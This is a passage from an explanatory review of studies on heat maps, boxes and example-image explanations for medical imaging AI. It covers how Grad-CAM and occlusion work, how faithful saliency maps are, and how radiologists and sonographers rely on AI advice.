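Martin reports that average accuracy across the 15 findings rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with the model. Agarwal and colleagues found no improvement, but the two results are compatible because Agarwal and colleagues measured distance from the panel's verdict on two findings. By the panel's standard, the 15 findings were present in only about 6% of readings, and accuracy is a poor guide when findings are that rare.

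Since there is no reliable predictor of how a radiologist will respond to a model, Yu and colleagues suggest measuring each radiologist's response directly before deciding whether to provide it. Judging by how much the gain varied from patient to patient in Martin's analysis, a radiologist would have to read radiographs from roughly 340 patients, both with and without the model, to measure their gain to within one percentage point, and the average gain was only half a point.

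## Heat maps: what they show and how readers use them

A heat map shows the location that was missing from the display in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Developers can easily add heat maps to a finished model because computing them doesn't require retraining.

### How Grad-CAM and occlusion work

Grad-CAM takes its name from the paper that introduced it, *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional networks, which search an image for small patterns and combine these, layer by layer, into larger ones. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained such a network, DenseNet-121, on chest X-rays for *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* It produces 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 squares. To explain why the network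 flagged pneumonia, Grad-CAM goes through these steps:

1. For each grid, calculate how much the pneumonia score would rise if the values in the grid rose slightly, averaged over all its squares. This is the grid's weight. It is negative if the pattern counts against pneumonia.
2. Multiply every grid by its weight and add the results, square by square. If one pattern has a value of 3 in some square and a weight of 0.5, and another has a value of 2 and a weight of −0.25, the two together contribute 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.
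3. Set negative totals to zero, stretch the 10 by 10 result to the size of the X-ray and colour it.

The smooth patches on the screen are therefore much less precise than they look. If the X-ray covers a width of 40 cm, each square is 4 cm across, wider than the largest lung nodule. The last step also discards all the evidence against the finding.

Occlusion doesn't need access to the inside of the network. The software covers one part of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score falls, then moves the cover to the next part. Suppose a model gives an X-ray a score of 0.80 for a collapsed lung, and the software divides the image into nine squares. These are the scores with each square covered:

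| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Middle | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Bottom | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Covering the middle right square lowers the score by 0.55, so that square gets the strongest colour. Covering the top right square lowers the score by only 0.10, so it gets a faint colour, and the rest stay almost blank. If the middle right square contains a chest drain and the top right square contains the edge of the collapsed lung, the map shows that the model relies mostly on the drain.

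Real maps use much smaller covers, which takes a lot of computing. For *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) mapped lung CT scans with a cover of 4 × 4 × 4 points. At that size, a scan of 128 × 128 × 128 points needs 32,768 runs of the model. Occlusion can also miss what a model uses. If the X-ray showed two drains and either one was enough for a score of 0.80, covering them one at a time would not change the score, so the map would highlight neither.

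### Marking the disease or marking what the model used

The map in this example is faithful but not plausible. Researchers test whether a map is plausible, meaning that it marks the disease, by comparing it with an outline drawn by radiologists. The map of the drain fails this comparison. Researchers test whether a map is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model, by changing the model and checking whether the map changes too. The map of the drain would change if the model stopped using drains.

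The opposite can also happen. An edge detector is a simple program that traces the contours in any picture without using a diagnostic model. On an X-ray of a collapsed lung, it would trace the edge of the lung, among other things, and could match a radiologist's outline quite well. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that its output looks strikingly similar to the maps from some popular explanation methods.

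They then tested the methods by replacing the learned weights in trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another, until none were left. Grad-CAM maps changed, and so did plain gradient maps, which colour each pixel by how much a small change in it would alter the score. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same, as did maps that combine it with Grad-CAM. Looking at a map is a poor way to judge it, because with some other methods people could still make out a bird after the researchers had randomised much of the network, even though the measured correlation with the original map had disappeared.

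In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could learn only by memorising them. If a heat map of a CT scan looks the same whether the model learned from real or random diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis. Guided backpropagation again did badly, and still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when the network had learned nothing useful about digits.

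These tests used everyday photographs and small pictures of digits and clothes, and the choice of pictures affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and this time guided backpropagation passed. If a picture shows a single bird, good and bad maps will both highlight the bird, so the test does not distinguish them well.

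Passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence that a map is faithful. A Grad-CAM map flipped left to right would pass, because it would also change with the weights, but it would highlight the wrong lung. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer of their chest X-ray models, the new Grad-CAM maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.03 for DenseNet-121). This confirms that Grad-CAM maps depend on the model in radiology too, but not that they describe it correctly.

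### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

The best-known comparison of heat maps with radiologists is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Saporta, Gui and colleagues. It covered seven heat-map methods and ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. The test images were 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients at Stanford. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which reuses these X-rays to test newer models that handle both text and images, reports that radiologists outlined each finding and three other radiologists then marked the same images to show how well a person could do. One measure was the hit rate, the share of findings for which a chosen point fell inside the outline. That point was either the strongest point of the heat map or the one a radiologist picked as most representative.

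Heat maps located findings less accurately than the radiologists did. Grad-CAM was furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from its coarse grid. It located findings better when the model was more confident.

Chapagai and colleagues applied the same measure to two models of their own in 2026. On 520 findings from the Stanford images, the Grad-CAM maps of DenseNet-121 had a hit rate of 57.5%, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network that Grad-CAM was not designed for, the rate was 38.1%. Hit rates also varied greatly between findings. DenseNet-121's maps hit an enlarged heart 96% of the time at the hospital that supplied its training data, but hit thickening of the lung's lining 5% of the time at two hospitals in Hanoi. The heart is large and always in roughly the same place, so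 a map that pointed to the middle of every chest might score well on it.

When a heat map misses the diseased area, readers can't tell from the hit rate alone whether the map misrepresented a model that did use that area or correctly showed that the model used something else. A hospital needs a better map in the first case and a better model in the second.

### Whether a map can reveal a wrong prediction

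A radiologist verifying an output needs to know whether the heat map looks different when the model is wrong. Many developers don't test this. For *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 model for chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps, gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, and found that 95% at least partly matched the expected area. But all 100 came from correct predictions, so the review didn't test whether maps for wrong predictions look just as good.

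Chapagai and colleagues compared heat maps for right and wrong predictions on 25,554 X-rays from the training hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. Depending on the site, between 47% and 64% of the findings that DenseNet-121 flagged were not there. The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of the colour that fell inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 96% of the colour, the ratio is 1.6. Typical ratios were between 1.55 and 1.67 for both right and wrong flags.

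They measured how well the ratio separated correct flags from incorrect ones by calculating its AUROC (0.5 is chance), and compared this score with the AUROC of the model's confidence.

| DenseNet-121 flags | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the map on the chest | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| The model's confidence | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Confidence was a modest guide to which flags were wrong at every site, while the map helped only in Hanoi, and less than confidence did. In Hanoi, 57% of the flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half would have reduced this to 42%, and keeping the half with the most concentrated maps would have reduced it to 50%. At the training hospital, choosing flags by their maps gave a slightly higher share of wrong flags than keeping them all. Adding the ratio to a rule based on confidence never improved the rule noticeably.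 It made the rule worse in Hanoi, because flags with more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to be wrong at the training hospital, the reverse of the pattern in Hanoi.

The ratio is a crude measure because it doesn't distinguish colour on a suspicious shadow from colour on a rib, a difference a radiologist would notice at once. The results rule out a simple automatic check, but no radiologists looked at the maps in this study, and a careful reader might do better.

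Even faithful heat maps may not help radiologists much in spotting a model's false alarms. Most false alarms presumably come from something that resembles the disease, such as a harmless shadow in the lung. A faithful map will highlight that shadow and look as sensible as a map of a real tumour. It shows the radiologist where to look, but the radiologist still has to judge from the X-ray whether the shadow is a tumour. In networks like DenseNet-121, the values Grad-CAM computes across the image, before it removes the negative ones, add up to the model's score (apart from a constant), so someone who treats a high score and a bright map as two reasons to believe the model is counting the same evidence twice.

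### Looking for shortcuts

Heat maps might be more useful during validation, for checking whether a model has learned something it shouldn't have. In 2016, researchers used an explanation method called LIME to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) cite this example in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* and test whether the approach works for X-rays.

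The researchers trained a network to estimate the stage of bone development from X-rays of hands. They pasted the letters "MGH", like a hospital's tag, onto every X-ray of a child before puberty. The network learned to rely on the tag. When the researchers added it to other X-rays, more than 85% of the predictions changed to "before puberty".

Heat maps exposed this shortcut as long as the tag was in the picture. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that showed only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. Maps from the four methods they tried scored between 0.65 and 0.81. An engineer who looked at a few of them would have seen that the network was relying on the tag instead of the bones.

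But the engineer can see the tag highlighted only on X-rays that contain it, so a hospital could easily miss this kind of problem. If a model learned to use the markings of the hospital where its developers collected the data, a second hospital that checks heat maps on its own patients' X-rays will never see those markings highlighted.

A highlighted tag doesn't prove that the model uses the tag as a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues also made maps for a network that demonstrably ignored the tag, and these still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for similarity to the map that showed only the tag. Heat maps seem to highlight conspicuous objects whether or not the model uses them. The study did not test Grad-CAM or occlusion, which might raise fewer false alarms, but neither could highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

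A heat map can only show where something is, so it is poorly suited to revealing shortcuts that have no location, such as a model's response to overall sharpness or contrast. When the researchers blurred the background instead of adding a tag, the maps failed to reveal the shortcut, even though the researchers knew what they were looking for. Real models learn such shortcuts too. One that detected hip fractures relied on the type of scanner, which can affect the look of the whole image.

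Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median answer for a classifier that relied on a shortcut was 4. With heat maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. So the maps made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median was 2 only in the group that received both a warning and a different kind of explanation, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names.

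*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a score for comparing how well they do it.

A hospital that suspects a model of using a particular marking as a shortcut can test for this more directly than with a heat map. It can add the marking to a few hundred images, or cover it up, and count how many predictions change. This gives a clear answer, but someone must first think of the marking. Half of the senior radiologists in the survey by Ketabi and colleagues doubted that explanations would reveal a model's bias, and this evidence supports a similar doubt about shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

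### What radiologists see in a highlighted area

Even if a map is faithful, the radiologist still has to work out what the coloured area contains. Gandomkar and colleagues tested this at a conference in 2019 by showing 36 radiologists occlusion maps for 20 lung-screening CT scans, half with cancer and half without. The model had misclassified five of the scans. The radiologists marked the important areas and described them in the words they would use in a report, which produced 1,009 descriptions of 41 areas.

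Only five of the 41 areas (12%) received the same main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", from every radiologist who marked them. Unanimity is a very strict standard with about 25 descriptions per area. Even if each description had a 92% chance of matching the usual label, independently of the others, all 25 would match only 0.92^25 = 12% of the time.

Actual agreement was lower. On average, about 70% of radiologists agreed on the label when the model had classified the scan correctly. For misclassified scans, the figure was 66% if the patient was healthy and 50% if the patient had cancer, though with so few scans these differences could be chance. So when a map highlights a spot, a sizeable minority of radiologists will have a different idea of what the model has found.

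The experiment probably exaggerated the problem, because radiologists saw only one slice of each scan. They could not scroll through neighbouring slices to tell a nodule from a blood vessel, as the chest radiologists observed by Lebovitz and colleagues did. A tool could also avoid much of the confusion by printing the word "nodule" next to the coloured area. Gandomkar and colleagues recommend adding such descriptions.

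The radiologists' descriptions also suggest that false alarms are hard to reject. In the three healthy patients whom the model had classified as having cancer, most radiologists called the highlighted area a nodule. They used words that suggest cancer, such as "lobulated", more often than for the other healthy patients. The nodules may really have looked suspicious, which would explain the model's mistake. But the radiologists knew how the model had classified each scan, and this may have influenced their wording.

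### Wrong suggestions with a heat map

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect radiologists from bad advice. Ninety-two radiologists, most of them in Iran and the rest in Europe, graded both breasts on 15 mammograms using the BI-RADS scale, making 2,760 decisions in total. They believed the suggestions they were shown came from a real AI system, but the researchers had written them. Of the 30 suggestions, 22 were right and eight were wrong by one or two grades.

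The experiment had two parts. In the first, one group saw only the suggestions, another could also open a heat map, and a third could open both a heat map and a chart of the features that supposedly lay behind the suggestion, such as the shape of a mass or the patient's age. In the second part, everyone had both explanations, but the researchers first tried to influence their attitude with videos. One group watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, another watched one about its weaknesses, and a third watched one about both. A fourth group watched nothing.

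The radiologists opened the heat maps in 83% of the cases where they could, often before looking at the suggestion, and kept them open for 13% of the reading time. They looked at the chart of features for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

Across all seven groups combined, the radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and wrong 72% of the time when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a statistically significant difference to the radiologists' errors.

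The drop from 78% to 28% correct probably overstates the suggestions' effect. Nobody graded the same breasts without a suggestion, and the eight with wrong suggestions may have been harder to grade. The direction of the mistakes is better evidence that the suggestions influenced the radiologists, because harder images alone would not explain why the errors followed the suggestions in both directions. When the suggested grade was too low, the radiologists' grade was also too low 73% of the time, and when it was too high, theirs was too high 58% of the time.

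The radiologists also made many errors by rejecting correct suggestions. Each saw 22 correct suggestions and got about 22% of those breasts wrong, or nearly five. Of the eight breasts with incorrect suggestions, they got 72% wrong, or nearly six. Over the whole experiment they were right 64% of the time, but would have been right 73% of the time if they had always accepted the suggestion. An explanation could have helped with both kinds of error, but there is no sign that it helped much with either.

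The experiment could still have missed a moderate benefit from heat maps, because its 92 participants were split into seven groups of about 13 on average. The maps were also artificial. A senior radiologist drew them by colouring the areas most likely to look diseased, so they were plausible by design but contained no information about how a model had reached its answer. A real map might have exposed a wrong suggestion by highlighting something absurd, or might have misled people in some new way. The experiment shows that neat, expert-looking maps do not obviously protect against bad advice.

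### The heat map compared with the diagnosis

Other experiments show the heat map and the diagnosis one after the other, to see which changes people's minds. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists to classify 200 suspicious areas on mammograms as benign or malignant, and used biopsies to determine the right answers. The radiologists gave their own answer, then saw an occlusion map from a real model, and then the model's prediction and its certainty.

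Radiologists' accuracy was 75.0% alone, 75.3% with the heat map and 77.8% with full assistance. The model alone was right about 73% of the time, so radiologists with full assistance did better than the model or radiologists alone. When radiologists changed an answer because of the heat map alone, they were wrong 55% of the time, compared with 37% for the comparison changes. These figures don't quite fit together, because accuracy should have fallen slightly if most of the changes were mistakes, but either way the heat map alone had little or no effect on accuracy.

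Three of the four radiologists nevertheless considered the map a useful check on the model. They said they would revise their answer if the model was 70% to 80% certain and the map looked plausible. This rule is risky if wrong predictions also come with plausible maps, as they did in the chest X-ray models.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a much better result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without heat maps and then again with Grad-CAM maps. With the maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and they read about 25% faster. But they always saw the maps on the second reading, when they already knew the images, and no one read the images twice without maps for comparison. The strongest point of the map was inside the tumour 91% of the time, so the maps may have helped mainly by showing where the tumour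 was, which a box around it might have done just as well.

Two studies by the same research group looked at radiographers, who take X-rays. In Britain, some radiographers have extra training and also write diagnoses. *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) studied 12 of these reporting radiographers. Each interpreted 18 sets of X-rays of the arm, hand or shoulder. They saw the images first, then Grad-CAM maps, then the model's answer (abnormal or not).

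The study's aim was to learn how different feedback affects trust and makes people change their decisions, but participants said they would change a decision in only 2 of 216 responses, and that they might in 35. They answered after seeing both the map and the diagnosis, so the study could not have separated the effects of the two even if many had said they would switch.

In 144 cases where the radiographers saw something abnormal, they completely disagreed with the location on the heat map 46% of the time and fully agreed 22% of the time. Yet their majority view matched the model's diagnosis for 26 of the 30 sets of X-rays. Their trust was higher when they agreed with the model, and this link was stronger for the maps than for the diagnoses. A poor map can therefore reduce trust in a model even when its diagnosis is right. That would be reasonable if the map revealed that the model had used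 a shortcut, but if the map was just imprecise, it would lead readers to rely on the model too little.

The later study by Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, had more participants (54 students and 40 qualified radiographers). It used a deliberately weak model, which was right for 12 of 21 sets of X-rays. Each person saw three sets.

| Accuracy of all participants | No AI | After the heat map | After the diagnosis |
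|---|---|---|---|
| All X-rays | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Model right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| X-rays with an abnormality | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

Readers said they changed their minds more often after seeing the diagnosis, which came with a confidence percentage, than after seeing the map. Students reported doing so 23.5% of the time after the map and 32.7% after the diagnosis. For qualified radiographers, the figures were 14.3% and 19.3%.

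Part of the improvement after the diagnosis may have come from seeing all the images together. Participants judged each image separately before and after the map, but judged the whole set when they received the diagnosis. A fracture is often visible from only one angle, so seeing the whole set would help even without AI. The researchers asked for an opinion on the complete set just before showing the diagnosis, which would have separated the two effects, but they left those answers out of the analysis. The diagnosis itself probably had some influence, because accuracy rose by 13 points when the model was right and fell by about one point when it was wrong, whereas seeing more images should have helped in both cases.

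The heat map's harm on abnormal X-rays is easier to interpret because participants judged the same images immediately before and after seeing it. Rainey and colleagues report a statistically significant drop in performance, although the drop is larger in their text (from 65.9% to 57.6%) than in their table. One plausible reason for the drop is that participants took colour away from the fracture as a sign that the bone was normal.

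## Marked regions and example images compared

Besides heat maps, software can explain a diagnosis with a marked region, such as a box around the suspected finding, or with an example image. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment in which Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared boxes with example images.

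### Boxes against example images

Prinster and colleagues recruited 220 physicians in the United States. Of these, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Three quarters of the participants were residents. Each read eight chest X-rays with a short patient history. After they looked at each image, a fictional AI assistant gave them a diagnosis, a confidence percentage and an explanation. They could accept the advice, edit it, or reject it and write their own diagnosis.

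The advice was right for six of the X-rays and wrong for two, which the researchers picked at random for each physician. They also randomly assigned each physician to one kind of explanation. One group saw boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's, with a note that the software had found the two similar.

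| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians did clearly better with boxes when the advice was right and slightly worse with them when it was wrong, but the second difference could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, when the advice was wrong, boxes could have lowered accuracy by up to 11 percentage points or raised it by up to six. The published standard errors suggest more precision than that, but they seem to be based on all 1,735 answers in the experiment, and only 429 of those followed wrong advice.

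Whether boxes are better overall depends on how often the advice is right. If the estimates are accurate, boxes add 7.5 points when the advice is right and subtract 2.5 when it is wrong, so they are better overall if the advice is right more than a quarter of the time. Even if the true loss were 11 points, they would be better once the advice was right about 60% of the time. Most models that a hospital would consider buying should be right at least that often, so these results favour boxes over example images.

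About three fifths of the gain came from two of the eight X-rays. One showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, where it is easy to overlook behind the heart. Given correct advice, 97% of physicians diagnosed the hernia when shown a box and 80% when shown an example image. For the other X-ray, which showed a broken rib, the figures were 64% and 46%. The kind of explanation made almost no difference for one of the collapsed lungs and for a pneumonia.

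This pattern suggests that boxes helped mainly by showing physicians where to look. An example image of another patient's broken rib doesn't show which of this patient's ribs to check. A few radiologists in the prostate studies used heat maps the same way they might use boxes, to see where to look. Boxes should therefore help less when the findings are large and obvious.

### Agreeing faster

Prinster and colleagues also combined the physicians' decisions and speed into a measure called simple trust, although it measures reliance rather than trust. It is roughly the percentage of agreement with the advice divided by the seconds spent considering it, with a minus sign for disagreement. A physician who fully accepts the advice scores 10 after 10 seconds and 4 after 25 seconds. One who completely rejects it after 10 seconds scores −10.

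Prinster and colleagues describe simple trust as "reliance without verification". It was about 1.3 points higher with boxes than with example images, and the increase was similar for right and wrong advice. Physicians spent 19 to 20 seconds on advice with boxes and about 23 seconds on advice with an example image. The researchers warn that boxes may encourage over-reliance.

The score is weak evidence for that warning because it can rise without anyone changing a decision. Suppose physicians accept wrong advice three times out of four and reject it the rest of the time, whichever explanation they see. Their average score is (75 − 25) ÷ 23.5 = 2.1 if they always take 23.5 seconds, but 2.6 if they always take 19.5. The measured increase was larger than this, but a few very quick answers could account for the rest, since accepting advice after two seconds scores 50.

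Quick agreement isn't necessarily careless either. A box shows the physician where to look, so checking it should take less time than comparing two whole X-rays. If boxes had made physicians much more careless, their accuracy with wrong advice should have fallen, and there is no clear sign that it did. The more worrying result is that physicians in both groups got about three quarters of these cases wrong.

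The physicians didn't seem to notice how the explanations affected them. Their ratings of the advice's usefulness and their confidence in their own diagnoses did not clearly differ between the two groups. They were better at judging the advice itself. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice 1.2 points more useful than wrong advice, and the other physicians rated it 0.4 points more useful.

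In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who rated a box combined with a written report above the other explanations tested, including for speed and ease of understanding. But across all the explanations, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

### The effect of stated confidence

Prinster and colleagues found that the benefit of boxes also depended on who was reading and on the software's stated confidence, but only when the advice was correct. The table shows the odds of a correct diagnosis with boxes relative to the odds with example images.

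| Advice right | Stated confidence 65–79% | Stated confidence 80–94% |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | × 3.1 | × 1.8 (could be chance) |
| Other physicians | × 1.1 (could be chance) | × 5.1 |

If a physician would be right 85% of the time with example images, multiplying the odds of being right by 3.1 gives about 95%, and multiplying them by 1.8 gives about 91%.

The researchers conclude that boxes helped radiologists only at low confidence and other physicians only at high confidence. The conclusion about other physicians is better supported. Boxes may well have helped radiologists at high confidence too, and the experiment may have been too small to confirm it.

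Prinster and colleagues suggest that high-confidence boxes especially swayed the non-radiologists, while radiologists were sceptical of low-confidence example images. But the boxes and images themselves also changed with the stated confidence. To make the software seem realistic, the researchers used tighter boxes and classic example images when confidence was high, and looser boxes and subtler examples when it was low. An emergency physician may have been unable to find the problem inside a loose box, regardless of the percentage shown. A radiologist could probably find it in either kind of box, but might get little from a subtle example.

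The stated confidence was a random whole number from 65 to 94, so physicians could not use it to tell right advice from wrong. The advice was right three quarters of the time whatever the label, which was close to the average label of about 80%. The experiment therefore shows how a stated confidence can influence physicians, but not whether a real confidence estimate would help them.

### What the experiment left out

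No group received the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) made part of this comparison in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, using X-rays from the same set with and without marks. All of their advice was correct, however. Marks raised the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 points. Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which could be due to chance.

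These gains are smaller than the 7.5 points by which boxes beat example images. By rough subtraction, example images would score about three points below plain advice, which could mean they distracted people. A gap that small between two separate experiments could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the example images helped.

The nearest comparison for wrong advice is an earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), which gave 265 physicians the same eight X-rays without explanations. Its figures imply that when the advice was wrong, radiologists were right about 50% of the time and other physicians about 38%. Both rates are well above the 24% to 26% that Prinster and colleagues found with explanations, which might suggest that explanations make wrong advice more persuasive.

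The scoring probably explains much of the gap, however. In the 2021 experiment, anyone who rejected a wrong suggestion counted as right, even if their own diagnosis was also wrong, whereas Prinster and colleagues required the correct diagnosis. A doctor who doubted a suggested lung nodule but overlooked the broken rib would be scored as right in the first experiment and wrong in the second. So the low accuracy with wrong advice doesn't mean that physicians followed it three quarters of the time, because some will have rejected it and then made a different mistake.

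Prinster and colleagues also did not record a diagnosis before showing the advice, so they can't tell how many of the wrong answers came from over-reliance.

The explanations were also better than most software would produce. Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the example images, for both right and wrong diagnoses. As with the hand-drawn heat maps in the mammogram experiment, clinicians could not use these explanations to detect a model's faulty reasoning.

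### Adding a prediction, then an explanation

Researchers can measure what an explanation adds to a prediction by showing the same people first the prediction and then the explanation. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) did this in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* with ten UK clinicians, nine of them sonographers (who perform ultrasound scans) and one a doctor training in obstetrics. The clinicians estimated gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from ultrasound images of the fetal head.

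Sonographers normally estimate gestational age by measuring the head and consulting a growth chart. Here they had to judge it by eye, which nobody had trained them to do. They assessed 65 images three times, at least a day apart, first on their own, then with the model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation.

The explanation was real. The model, adapted from a network called ProtoPNet, makes its estimate by comparing the scan with pieces of earlier scans:

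1. It divides the scan into a grid of 7 by 7 squares and summarises each square as 128 numbers.
2. It compares the squares with stored squares from its training images and scores how well each stored square matches its closest counterpart in the new scan.
3. It multiplies each score by a weight for every possible age range, most of them two weeks wide, and adds up the results. The range with the highest total is its estimate.

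Suppose one stored square has a match score of 3 and a weight of 0.6 for the 30-to-32-week range. It adds 1.8 to that range's total. Another square with a score of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1.0. The software displayed the four stored squares that contributed most, with boxes and heat maps marking the matching areas in the old and new scans, so it combined the two kinds of explanation that Prinster and colleagues compared.

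Because the model uses these comparisons, the explanation is more faithful than a typical heat map. It is still incomplete, since the four squares accounted for 78.5% of the winning total on average, according to the supplement by Nicolson and colleagues. It also doesn't show how two squares are alike, because the network calculates similarity from its own 128 numbers. One clinician complained that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image".

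| | Image alone | With the model's estimate | With the explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate cut the average error by 7.8 days, and the explanation cut it by another 1.4. The 95% interval for the second reduction, calculated from the ten clinicians' individual changes, runs from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7. So the explanation may have helped more than half as much as the estimate did, or it may have increased the error. If clinicians generally vary as much as these ten, a study would need about 80 of them to have a good chance of detecting an improvement of 1.4 days.

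The fixed order is another problem. Everyone saw the explanation on their third pass through the same images, so some of the improvement could come from practice. A second group that repeated the task with only the estimate would have shown how much practice contributed.

A good estimate can leave little room for an explanation to improve accuracy. In a pilot with one clinician, reported in *Clinically Validating Explanations for Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2022), the model's estimate reduced the clinician's error from 23.3 to 9.2 days, and the explanation reduced it by another 0.8 days. In the main study, the model's own average error was 9.4 days, and the clinicians would have been much more accurate if they had copied its estimates than they were with all the help they received.

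Nicolson and colleagues found no clear evidence that explanations increased clinicians' trust in the model or their reliance on it. They had expected explanations to increase reliance by raising trust. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.5 to 3.1. Both changes could be due to chance, but they were in the opposite direction from the one expected. Over the whole study, clinicians also became less comfortable with the idea of using machine learning to estimate gestational age in their own practice.

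### Reliance when no answer is exactly right

An estimate of 210 days is almost never exactly right, so it can't be marked right or wrong as a diagnosis usually can. Nicolson and colleagues therefore judged the model against each clinician's first estimate. By their definition, a clinician should follow the model if its estimate is closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and has followed it if the clinician's new estimate is closer to the model's than the first one was.

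Suppose the true age is 210 days, the clinician first estimates 200 and the model predicts 215. The model is off by five days and the clinician by ten, so moving to 212 is appropriate reliance and staying at 200 is under-reliance. If the model had predicted 225, it would have been off by 15 days, and moving towards it would have been over-reliance.

By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of the images with the estimate alone and 69.2% with the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the other cases were under-reliance.

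The measure avoids an arbitrary cut-off for what counts as right, but it doesn't account for how far people move their estimates. In the first example, a clinician who moved from 200 to 222 would count as relying appropriately, because 222 is closer to 215 than 200 is, even though the clinician's error would have grown from ten days to 12. The measure also exaggerates under-reliance. A clinician whose first estimate is within a day of the model's has no reason to change it, but still counts as under-relying if the model is slightly closer to the truth.

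A second measure, the weight of advice, takes the size of the move into account:

weight of advice = (first estimate − new estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate)

A clinician who changes an estimate from 200 to 212 when the model's estimate is 215 has moved 12/15 of the way towards the model, which is a weight of 0.8. The average weight was 0.65 with the model's estimate alone and 0.71 with the explanation, a difference that could again be due to chance. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues moved only about a fifth of the way towards the model's probability. The sonographers probably changed their estimates more readily because the task was new to them.

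### How individuals differed

With explanations, six of the ten clinicians became more accurate and four became less accurate. The changes ranged from an improvement of 7.1 days to a worsening of 4.6. These five show how differently they behaved:

| Clinician | Answers within the model's range, before and after explanations | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 49% → 98% | −7.1 days |
| B | 29% → 37% | −7.1 days |
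| C | 100% → 100% | −1.1 days |
| D | 100% → 100% | +0.4 days |
| E | 97% → 69% | +4.4 days |

Clinician A said the explanations improved their trust and understanding, and began to agree with the model almost every time. Clinician E wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped looking at its estimates. Such large shifts over 65 images are unlikely to be chance. Clinicians C and D stayed within the model's range throughout, so their small changes reflect only where in that range they answered. Changes of about a day are therefore not worth interpreting.

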